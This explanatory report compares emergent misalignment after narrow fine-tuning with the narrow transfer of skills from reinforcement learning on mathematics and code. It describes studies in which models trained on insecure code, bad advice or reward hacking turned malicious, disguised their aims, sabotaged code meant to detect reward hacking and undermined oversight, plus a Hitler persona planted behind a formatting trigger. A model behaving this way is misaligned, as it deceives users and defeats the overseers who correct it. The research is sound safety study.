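# Why narrow fine-tuning shifts broad dispositions while skills transfer poorly

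## The two findings and the terms needed to compare them

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a chosen set of examples, after general training has given the model most of what it knows. Developers use it to fit a model to a purpose, such as writing code or answering medical questions. Fine-tuning is narrow when all the examples come from one subject area or one kind of task. Its effects are sometimes narrow too, but experiments since 2025 have produced two findings about them that are hard to reconcile.

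Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Skills spread less widely in *Breaking Barriers* (2025), where Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems. The model improved at mathematics and programming, but its accuracy fell on a group of tests covering law, medicine, finance and fact-checking.

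The two findings may mean that a model stores its character in one shared place and its competence in many separate ones. That conclusion depends on terms that different papers use differently, and on assumptions about what training does to a model.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast collection of mostly human-written text and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

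Predicting text well takes more than grammar, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives two examples. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a network has to carry out long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it has to track what David wants and what Linda does not know. Pretraining on this single objective therefore produces both skills and characters. The result is a base model, which can continue a physics paper or a villain's monologue equally well.

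Post-training turns the base model into a usable assistant. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly use this stage to improve capabilities too. In supervised fine-tuning, a person or a stronger model writes example answers, and training raises the probability of each of their tokens. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check finds which ones reached the correct result. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. In a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing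 from the problem. At any given step, this kind of training can therefore only strengthen what the model already does some of the time.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared the two methods by training two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned from a stronger model's written solutions, and the other learned from rewards based only on the correct final answers.

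Either method can adjust all the weights or only a small addition to them. The second option usually uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. The shorter dimension of these thin matrices is called the rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts about 131,000 at rank 16 and 8,192 at rank 1. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, which suggests that such training adds fairly little new information to the model.

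As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations. The list marks a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property of the output varies, such as how sarcastic it is. Researchers can induce the matching behaviour without further training by pushing the activations along a direction mid-computation, which is called steering. Wang and colleagues found such directions for misaligned personas, and Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built them for steps of reasoning. So finding a direction for a behaviour does not show whether that behaviour belongs to character or to competence.

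### What counts as a disposition and what counts as a skill

A disposition, such as honesty, recklessness or flattery, is a tendency to act in a certain way when several ways are open. A skill is the ability to get a kind of task right, measured by accuracy. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, make much the same distinction between what a system tends to do and what it can do, and they list 28 tendencies worth measuring, from risk aversion to altruism. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines a capability as any measurable behaviour on which a model's average score stays well above a baseline, across a range of questions and prompts and despite small changes of wording. That definition would count reliable flattery as a capability, which would remove the distinction that this report's puzzle depends on.

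Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. Their starting point is a standard model from educational testing. A test-taker with ability θ faces a question of difficulty b, and the chance of success is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and a sets how steep it is. More ability always helps. For a tendency they use two such curves, one for each end of an acceptable range from L to U:

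P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − L)) · σ(a(U − θ)),

with A as a scaling factor. The result is a hill: success is likely inside the range and unlikely on either side. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, so caution helps up to a point and then hurts.

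As U goes to infinity, the second formula becomes the first. In this framework, a skill is therefore a special case of a tendency, one that a model cannot have too much of, and the two differ only in the shape of a curve. This is a reason not to treat the border between them as obvious. The framework only partly fits the present question because in it a tendency is measured by its effect on success at a task, whereas malice would be a problem even in a model that passed every test.

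A persona is a consistent pattern of behaviour that a model can produce, like that of a single character, and it includes many dispositions. Marks and colleagues hold that a pretrained model can simulate many personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and machines in its training text, and that post-training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. This is the default persona, which the model shows when no prompt asks for another. Romero and colleagues complain that the AI literature often confuses personas with personality. For them, a persona is closer to a description (a middle-aged grocery executive who likes bowling), and personality traits affect how it is expressed. Researchers who study fine-tuning usually use the term in the first, looser sense.

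A domain is a subject area or kind of task, such as medical advice, mathematics or contract law. Transfer is a change, for better or worse, in behaviour or accuracy on out-of-domain tasks, meaning tasks from domains absent from the fine-tuning data. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. Zero means no transfer, and a negative value means a loss on the other tasks.

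How much transfer a study finds depends on how it defines its domains. Hu and colleagues use three large ones: mathematics, code, and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes law, medicine and finance. Their mathematics-trained model got better at programming, which counts as transfer under this division. If mathematics and code were grouped into one domain of formal problem-solving, the same improvement would be in-domain learning.

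### Four cases on the border

Several of the most important behaviours are partly disposition and partly skill. One way to separate the two is to change something that gives no information about how to solve the task, such as a word in the prompt. If the missing behaviour then appears, the model already had the ability but was not using it.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models that leave an error uncorrected are unable to correct it or are able to but don't. Tsui planted identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed most of that gap, so the failure looks like a disposition. But planted mistakes may be easier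 to catch than real ones. When Tsui presented models with errors they had actually made, as though the user had made them, the models caught only between 4.3% and 10.8%. The errors they missed could reflect a lack of skill.

Admitting uncertainty has a similar structure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with defects such as a missing quantity. Four of the five abstained on fewer than half of these problems. Yet a simple classifier applied to the models' activations could usually tell the defective problems from the sound ones, with an accuracy above 80% for most models by the end of the reasoning. *AbstentionBench* (2025) describes the same mismatch in the models' text, where the reasoning expresses doubt but the final answer does not. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient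 Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but kept reasoning anyway. So a habit of answering overrides what the model has already worked out. Skill also matters, since noticing that a problem lacks a necessary number requires mathematics, and the larger models in Liu and colleagues' tests tended to do better.

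The habit of reasoning at length before answering has little value by itself, but other reasoning habits can improve accuracy. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) prepared a small model for reinforcement learning on a number puzzle. Training it first on long strings of placeholder tokens brought no benefit. Training it first on worked solutions that included checking steps and abandoning dead ends helped a great deal, and it helped just as much when the solutions were wrong. The model evidently learned a way of approaching the problem, but because this raised accuracy, anyone looking only at test scores would have recorded a gain in skill.

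Refusal is the closest to a pure disposition. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison is often capable of explaining it. But refusing all harmful requests and only those also takes skill, because the model must recognise harmful requests in disguise. Refusals also distort measurements of skill, because declining to answer a medical question scores the same as answering it wrongly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that, conversely, tests of tendencies often fail to separate them from capability or refusal mechanisms.

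Classifying measurements is safer than classifying behaviours. How often a model checks, hedges or refuses when it could do otherwise is a measure of disposition. The share of its answers that are correct is a measure of skill, though a changed habit may account for part of any increase.

### The puzzle as an argument

With these terms, the contrast between the insecure-code model and the mathematics model becomes a short argument:

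1. Narrow fine-tuning shifts dispositions broadly.
2. Narrow fine-tuning raises skills only narrowly.
3. Therefore models represent character and competence differently.

The claim about dispositions has support well beyond insecure code. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained in a single domain to flatter or to invent facts did the same in domains they had not seen, although an evil character transferred more weakly. The form of the data seems to matter as well as its content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found that training on human-written documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training on synthetic instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. The breadth of the shift is also a matter of degree. *Is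 Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) shows that one can often predict how frequently a trained persona will appear in another domain from its frequency in the training domain.

Some results directly contradict the claim that skills transfer poorly. The copy that Huan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved on tasks outside mathematics, including some that need little reasoning. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports another case. Poor transfer may depend on the training method or the pair of domains, rather than being a general property of skills.

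The two premises also differ in scope, since one covers any shift in a disposition and the other covers only improvement in a skill. Huan and colleagues' other copy, the one trained on written solutions, lost accuracy on tests of conversation and of following instructions, so narrow training did have a broad effect on measured skill, but a harmful one. Emergent misalignment is also a change for the worse, so it may be fairer to compare it with damage to skills.

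Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that the two kinds of training set the model comparable tasks, which they may not. A pretrained model was trained on text that includes many villains, so making it malicious may take only selection, which means making the model more likely to use something it can already produce. Getting better at law may take acquisition, which means building an ability the model did not have before, and algebra problems don't contain the rules of contract law. This difference could produce the observed pattern even in a model that stored character and competence in the same way.

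The two findings are also judged by different standards. Researchers would report a dramatic spread if a model that almost never gave malicious answers started giving them one time in five, but they would consider one in five correct answers to legal questions a poor result. The two opening examples also used different training methods, supervised fine-tuning for the insecure code and reinforcement learning for the mathematics. Wang and colleagues have since produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning too, so the training method cannot be the whole explanation, but it may still account for some of the difference in how broadly the effects spread.

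## Narrow training that changes behaviour everywhere

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. They had fine-tuned models on choices between safe and risky bets to test whether the models could describe their own attitude to risk. One such model described its decision-making as "bold", although words like "risk" did not appear in the training data, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The researchers then fine-tuned a model on insecure code and asked it to rate its own alignment, meaning how well its aims fit with human values, out of 100, and its answer was 40. After that, they started asking it questions unrelated to code.

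### The insecure-code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on these examples, the researchers asked it eight open-ended questions, many times each, on subjects such as its wishes or its thoughts about humans and AI. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. The model proposed enslaving humans, praised the Nazis, and suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

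The researchers had selected those eight questions. The rate was lower, at 5.9%, on 48 other questions that they had registered in advance. That is still a large increase from nearly zero, but the model answered like an ordinary assistant most of the time.

The change also appears on standard tests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication on GPT-4o in which misalignment rose on all six benchmarks, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods) and 13.4 on the paper's own alignment benchmark. A fall in truthfulness is ambiguous by itself, because a model can give a false answer out of ignorance as well as dishonesty, but ignorance is a less likely explanation for advice to poison a spouse.

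Before publishing, Betley's team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. They rated the actual results "highly surprising", especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The respondents rated surprise and didn't estimate probabilities, so the survey can't show how unlikely they would have thought the outcome. Still, what specialists knew about fine-tuning in early 2025 had evidently not led them to expect it.

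Evans, who worked on the experiments, showed in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that misaligned answers gradually become more common during training, as insecure code does. A gap between this model and one trained on secure code appears very early.

### What the controls rule out

Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so the researchers also trained several comparison models. They trained one on the same coding requests answered with secure code, and it showed no misalignment, so extra training on programming is not enough to produce the effect.

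The insecure code does not seem to have simply removed the model's safety training. That would have produced a jailbroken model, one that complies with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues made a jailbroken model by fine-tuning on examples of compliance, and it gave almost no malicious answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model did give such answers but, as Evans points out, still refused most harmful requests, including one for a napalm recipe.

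The most informative control kept the insecure code and changed the request. In the original dataset, the assistant gives a beginner insecure code without warning them. In this "educational" version, the user explicitly asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. Models trained on the educational version gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Both sets of models had learned to write the same code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference.

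Later results make this control look less clear-cut. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained seven copies of GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the educational data and found that they behaved well on the standard questions. When they added a sentence about preparing class materials and a note that the purpose was legitimate to each question, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same additions. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models by Dickson in which the educational version caused less misalignment than the insecure version but significantly more than no fine-tuning. In the citing paper's own experiments, neither version consistently caused more misalignment than the other. A benign reason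 for the code thus reduces the effect, and in some models it may only restrict the effect to certain prompts.

### Bad advice, small models and reinforcement learning

Code was one of the weaker triggers. Turner and colleagues, at Imperial College London, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. These models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) reached this rate while 99% of its answers remained coherent. Coherence matters because a badly damaged model may say something alarming by chance. Turner's group worked with models as small as half a billion parameters, and produced the effect by adding a rank-1 LoRA correction, the smallest kind, to a single weight matrix.

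Wang and colleagues tested the range of possible triggers more systematically. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For every question they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and then fine-tuned three copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

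Their standard for misalignment was stricter than Betley's. An answer had to show an intent to harm or control people, or promote something illegal or unethical, so one that only expressed a wish for more power did not count. Training on subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd or satirical answers, which the graders excluded as incoherent.

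Two results count against the suspicion that emergent misalignment is a by-product of safety training, which might teach a model what a bad assistant is like while teaching it to be a good one. Evans reports the same effect in base models, which have had no safety training, and at higher rates than in finished assistants tested the same way. The test presented each question in a format resembling a coding task because the base models otherwise replied with code. Wang's team repeated their experiments on a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and found about as much misalignment as in the ordinary version.

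Another worry was that the thousands of wrong answers, written by a language model told to answer wrongly, might carry traces of a generally bad character that a second model could copy. Reinforcement learning gives a model much less to copy, since each attempt earns only a number. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance. Many of these runs produced broadly misaligned models. The helpful-only version of o3-mini became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained version, a difference that had not appeared with supervised fine-tuning. The models also became less coherent as training went on, so the researchers reported results from the last point where incoherence was below a set limit.

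Even training data with hardly any meaning can change how a model behaves on other tasks. In one of Betley's experiments, a model instructed to be evil wrote sequences that often included numbers such as 666 and 1488 (a neo-Nazi code). The researchers then fine-tuned another model on the sequences without the instruction. That model gave malicious answers to questions formatted like the training prompts. Asked how to make a quick buck, it replied, "Scam, steal, lie, cheat, manipulate."

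### Cheating that spreads to sabotage

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately trained the bad behaviour into models, but reward hacking can arise without anyone wanting it. A model reward hacks when it gets the reward in reinforcement learning without doing the task as its developers intended, for example by tampering with the test that checks its code.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else changes when a model learns to manipulate its rewards. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to do this, then trained it in real programming environments (The Decoder, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*). When the model learned to cheat, its scores rose sharply on all the team's measures of misalignment (IBTimes UK, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*). In half of its responses the model disguised its real aims, and in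 12% of cases it sabotaged code that would have helped researchers detect reward hacking (Evoke Security, a security company's blog, 2025). It also told a user that people drink small amounts of bleach all the time and are usually fine (Futurism, *Anthropic Researchers Startled When an AI Model Turned Evil*).

The timing is good evidence that learning to cheat caused the rest, though the hints make the experiment less natural than it might seem. A similar experiment by Wang and colleagues had a milder outcome. Their model, trained to cheat on real coding problems, gave no malicious answers on the main test, but on other tests it was more deceptive, made up more facts and was more likely to undermine human oversight. From the main test alone, they would have concluded that the cheating had not spread.

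Four members of the Anthropic group later built a model called Hacker-Opus to study the problem further. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues report that the starting version never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks before it learned to reward hack. They call reward hacking a plausible cause of the later attacks. This before-and-after comparison supports that view but doesn't rule out other effects of the same long training run.

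### Ninety facts about one man

None of the training examples needs to be bad in itself. In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Many harmless people could have given any one of these answers. They added a distinctive formatting instruction to the 90 questions and mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples.

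Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same dataset and tested it with that instruction in the prompt. When asked its name, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard eight questions were misaligned. The change affected topics as different as taste in music and views on world domination, but the model behaved normally without the short formatting instruction.

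The 90 examples changed the persona GPT-4.1 answered as. They did not need to teach it anything about Hitler, because it could already identify the biography as his. The experiment is therefore a particularly clear case of fine-tuning selecting a persona the model could already produce rather than teaching it a new one.

### How broad the change really is

Most of these studies test models on a few questions and report one rate of misalignment. That rate can depend on which model grades the answers and where the threshold is set. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured the spread in more detail. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery, discrimination and help with weapons of mass destruction. They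 left out any item from the same subject area as the training data. For twelve of the thirteen datasets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls hardly changed.

Models differ in how often they behave badly before any fine-tuning, so the researchers measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is

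Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that goes from 60% deceptive answers to 80% scores 0.5, the same as a model that goes from 0% to 50%. This matters most for deception, where the original models already gave deceptive answers between 46% and 70% of the time, so a high score can reflect a fairly small rise.

Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost seven points on tests of capability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be lost competence. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, the fine-tuning method reached the attention components of only 16 of its 64 layers, which may explain why so little changed. Other results also vary by model. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment in Betley's tests unless the researchers asked it for code, while GPT-4.1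 showed more than GPT-4o. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models. By contrast, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure code lowered alignment in all four models it covers, two from OpenAI and two much larger Qwen models.

Narrow fine-tuning does change behaviour broadly, but which behaviours change, and by how much, depends on the model and the training data, and Betley's eight questions can miss the change. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same misalignment rate on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's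 questions, yet the score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Wang's team had noticed something similar in GPT-4o, where insecure code led more often to talk of control and privacy violations, and bad advice led to more bad advice.

### Training on good conduct

Good conduct might spread from narrow training just as bad conduct does. The first sign of this came from attempts to repair misaligned models. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which removed nearly all the misalignment. A similarly short run on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original training, left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. But these runs only returned the model to its usual behaviour, so they don't show whether narrow training can make a model better than it originally was.

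In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. The baseline model trained on a standard mix of tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mix with conversations designed to reward fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty, willingness to accept correction, and care to avoid needless risk.

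A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, together with criteria for grading the answer. In many conversations, a good answer conflicts with what the user wants. In one, a user wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visitor arrives in 50 minutes. This would mean updating the robots' software while most of them are in the middle of a job. A good answer avoids the update if possible, or limits it to a few robots at their chargers, and keeps a way to undo it.

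The researchers then ran both models on 53 independently built evaluations covering deception, cheating on code, safety, health and more. The model with the 5% did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, but by only 3.6 points on average, so the 9.1-point figure may overstate what users would notice.

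Data from twelve domains is broad, so Jagadeesh and colleagues' next model is a closer parallel to the insecure-code experiment. They trained it with a 5% that consisted only of health conversations and tested it on 19 evaluations unrelated to health. It beat the baseline on 17 of them, 14 significantly, with an average gain of 11.3 points. The score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and the score for not deceiving in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. On an evaluation drawn from Betley's work, the gain from 0.840 to 0.877 was small and could have been chance, though there was little room to improve. In the reverse test, a model whose 5% left out health and science still improved on health evaluations.

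So good conduct learned in one domain does carry over to others. This is only roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, because the health conversations covered one subject but rewarded broad kinds of conduct. If a model rewarded for honesty about medicine becomes more honest about code, one disposition has spread to a new domain. The insecure-code model went further, from one kind of misconduct to others that look quite unlike it. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their training and evaluations may draw on the same underlying tendencies, and they regard this as part of their hypothesis.

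One control, which resembles Betley's educational dataset, kept the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the fifteen traits. On ten representative evaluations, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Exposure to difficult ethical situations was therefore not enough to produce the improvement, and as with the insecure code, the outcome depended on which conduct the training favoured in those situations.

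More frequent refusals can't account for most of the trait-trained model's gain. When the researchers compared only the cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher than the baseline on 19 of 20 evaluations. It did refuse more often, in 23.9% of answers on the alignment evaluations against 13.2% for the baseline, and in everyday conversations the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Users would probably notice some extra caution.

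The effect on skills fits less well with the contrast between character and competence. The trait-trained model scored 4.7 points higher than the baseline on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, even though it had spent slightly less of its training on standard tasks. Its gains in competition mathematics and instruction following were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers present these figures as evidence that the training did no harm, but do not explain the increases. More careful work habits may account for some of the gain.

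Good conduct also seemed to persist through later training on harmful data. The researchers fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice and did the same to a model from before the reinforcement learning. The earlier model showed ordinary emergent misalignment. Its score on general alignment questions fell by 0.46, compared with 0.07 for the trait-trained model. On the medical test HealthBench, the earlier model's score fell by 0.35 and the trait-trained model's by 0.31, so the trait-trained model did learn to give bad medical advice, but its misconduct spread much less. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that the comparison is weakened because the earlier model had not gone through any of this reinforcement learning. A long run on standard tasks alone might have provided some of the same protection.

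A test with hostile prompts avoids that problem by comparing the trait-trained model with the baseline that had equal training. Telling the models to act as bad medical advisers lowered the average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144 for the baseline, and from 0.455 to about 0.336 for the trait-trained model. Telling them to be careful advisers helped both about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to prompts.

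### How closely alignment scores move together

Results like these encourage the idea that a model has a single quality of character, which training can turn up or down. Jagadeesh and colleagues also collected direct evidence on this idea. They used the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations to check whether models that did well on one evaluation tended to do well on the others. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two evaluations rank the models in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

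The average correlation over all pairs of evaluations was 0.107. Shuffled data gave values between −0.019 and 0.029, so the link is real but weak. Knowing how a model ranks on flattery, for example, would usually reveal little about how it ranks on cheating. The single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation among the models accounted for only 28.2% of it, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data.

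If a single variable controlled all these behaviours, and the evaluations measured them well, the correlations should be much higher. But the evaluations may not measure them well, and correlations shrink towards zero when tests are noisy or nearly every model gets top marks. Some evaluations were also closely related to the trained traits. The researchers' combined trait score correlated at 0.85 with an internal test of factual accuracy and 0.84 with a test of deception, but only 0.25 on average with alignment evaluations.

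A weak correlation across released models is also consistent with training having broad effects. Released models differ in size, data and many other ways, and each difference may affect some behaviours and not others. A fine-tuning experiment changes one thing and can still push many behaviours in the same direction. The OpenAI run rewarded fifteen traits at once, so it could have improved 44 evaluations by strengthening several separate tendencies. The effects of training on insecure code are harder to explain that way, since the code contains one kind of misconduct, but the resulting behaviours still rose by very different amounts. Together, the results fit a handful of loosely connected tendencies better than a single scale from good to bad.

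## Skill gains that stay in their domain

Tests broadly support the claim that training a model on one subject makes it better at little else. Most of these tests use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they usually train on mathematics or programming because a computer can check the answers. Some of the gains and losses they record are changes in how a model presents its answers, not in what it can do.

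### Eighteen open models on sixteen tests

Hu and colleagues started with 466 reasoning models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and narrowed them to 18 that had gone through reinforcement learning on publicly disclosed data. The 18 models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared each model's results on 16 tests with those of the version from before reinforcement learning. Four tests cover mathematics, seven cover programming, and five cover knowledge-intensive reasoning. Of those five, two are on medicine, and one each is on law, finance and checking statements against tables.

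A model's change in a domain is its average change in accuracy on the tests in that domain, weighted by the number of answers:

Δ = Σ nₜ(A′ₜ − Aₜ) / Σ nₜ,

where nₜ is the number of answers the model gave on test t, and Aₜ and A′ₜ are its accuracy before and after training. Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains of the training data and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

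These averages depend heavily on a few models. Eight of the 18 lost accuracy even in their training domain, while two models from a series called Absolute Zero gained 30 and 25 points there. Without those two models, the average change is a loss of 0.2 points in-domain and 3.7 points out-of-domain, which narrows the gap from 6.1 points to about 3.4.

Some of the extreme scores also reflect whether the test could grade a model's answers, rather than the model's skill. One of the two Absolute Zero models solved 0.5% of a set of basic Python exercises before reinforcement learning and 76.8% afterwards. Its starting model specialised in code, so it could presumably write simple Python already but did not present its programs in a form the test could grade. Losses can have the same cause. Skywork-o1-Open, a model trained on mathematics and code, fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on the test of statements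 about tables. A table either supports a statement or contradicts it, so guessing would give a score of about 50%. The model must mostly have stopped giving usable answers, so its score is a poor measure of whether it could still read a table.

Hu and colleagues grouped the models by training domain, and training on either mathematics or code appeared to improve performance in both. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in programming. Models trained only on code gained 9.49 points in programming and 15.44 in mathematics. Models trained on either or both lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-intensive tests. However, three of the five code-only models came from the Absolute Zero series, so a change in the form of the answers may explain much of the code-only models' gain in mathematics.

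### Three runs from one small model

Published models differ in their data, training methods and starting points, so Hu and colleagues trained three copies of the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from a larger model's solutions. They trained each copy on 40,000 problems from one domain, with the same algorithm and settings. No copy's overall score on tests outside its domain improved significantly. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere.

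The scores on individual tests give a more detailed picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ten of the 16 tests.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics copy | Code copy | Knowledge copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
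| MBPP (basic Python) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical examinations) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

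In the controlled runs, mathematics training helped with programming, but code training did not clearly help with mathematics, although the published models seemed to show both effects. The mathematics copy improved on six of the seven programming tests. The code copy lost almost five points on GSM8K and changed by less than two points on the other three mathematics tests.

Results differed across law, medicine and finance. Legal accuracy hardly changed in any of the three runs. Medical accuracy rose on one test and fell on the other, where the starting score was so low that the model had little skill to lose. Most of the mathematics copy's loss on the knowledge-intensive tests came from finance, but the code copy lost accuracy there too, and the knowledge copy lost even more. This training evidently hurts performance on the finance test whatever the subject of the training problems, so the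 loss is not specific to learning mathematics.

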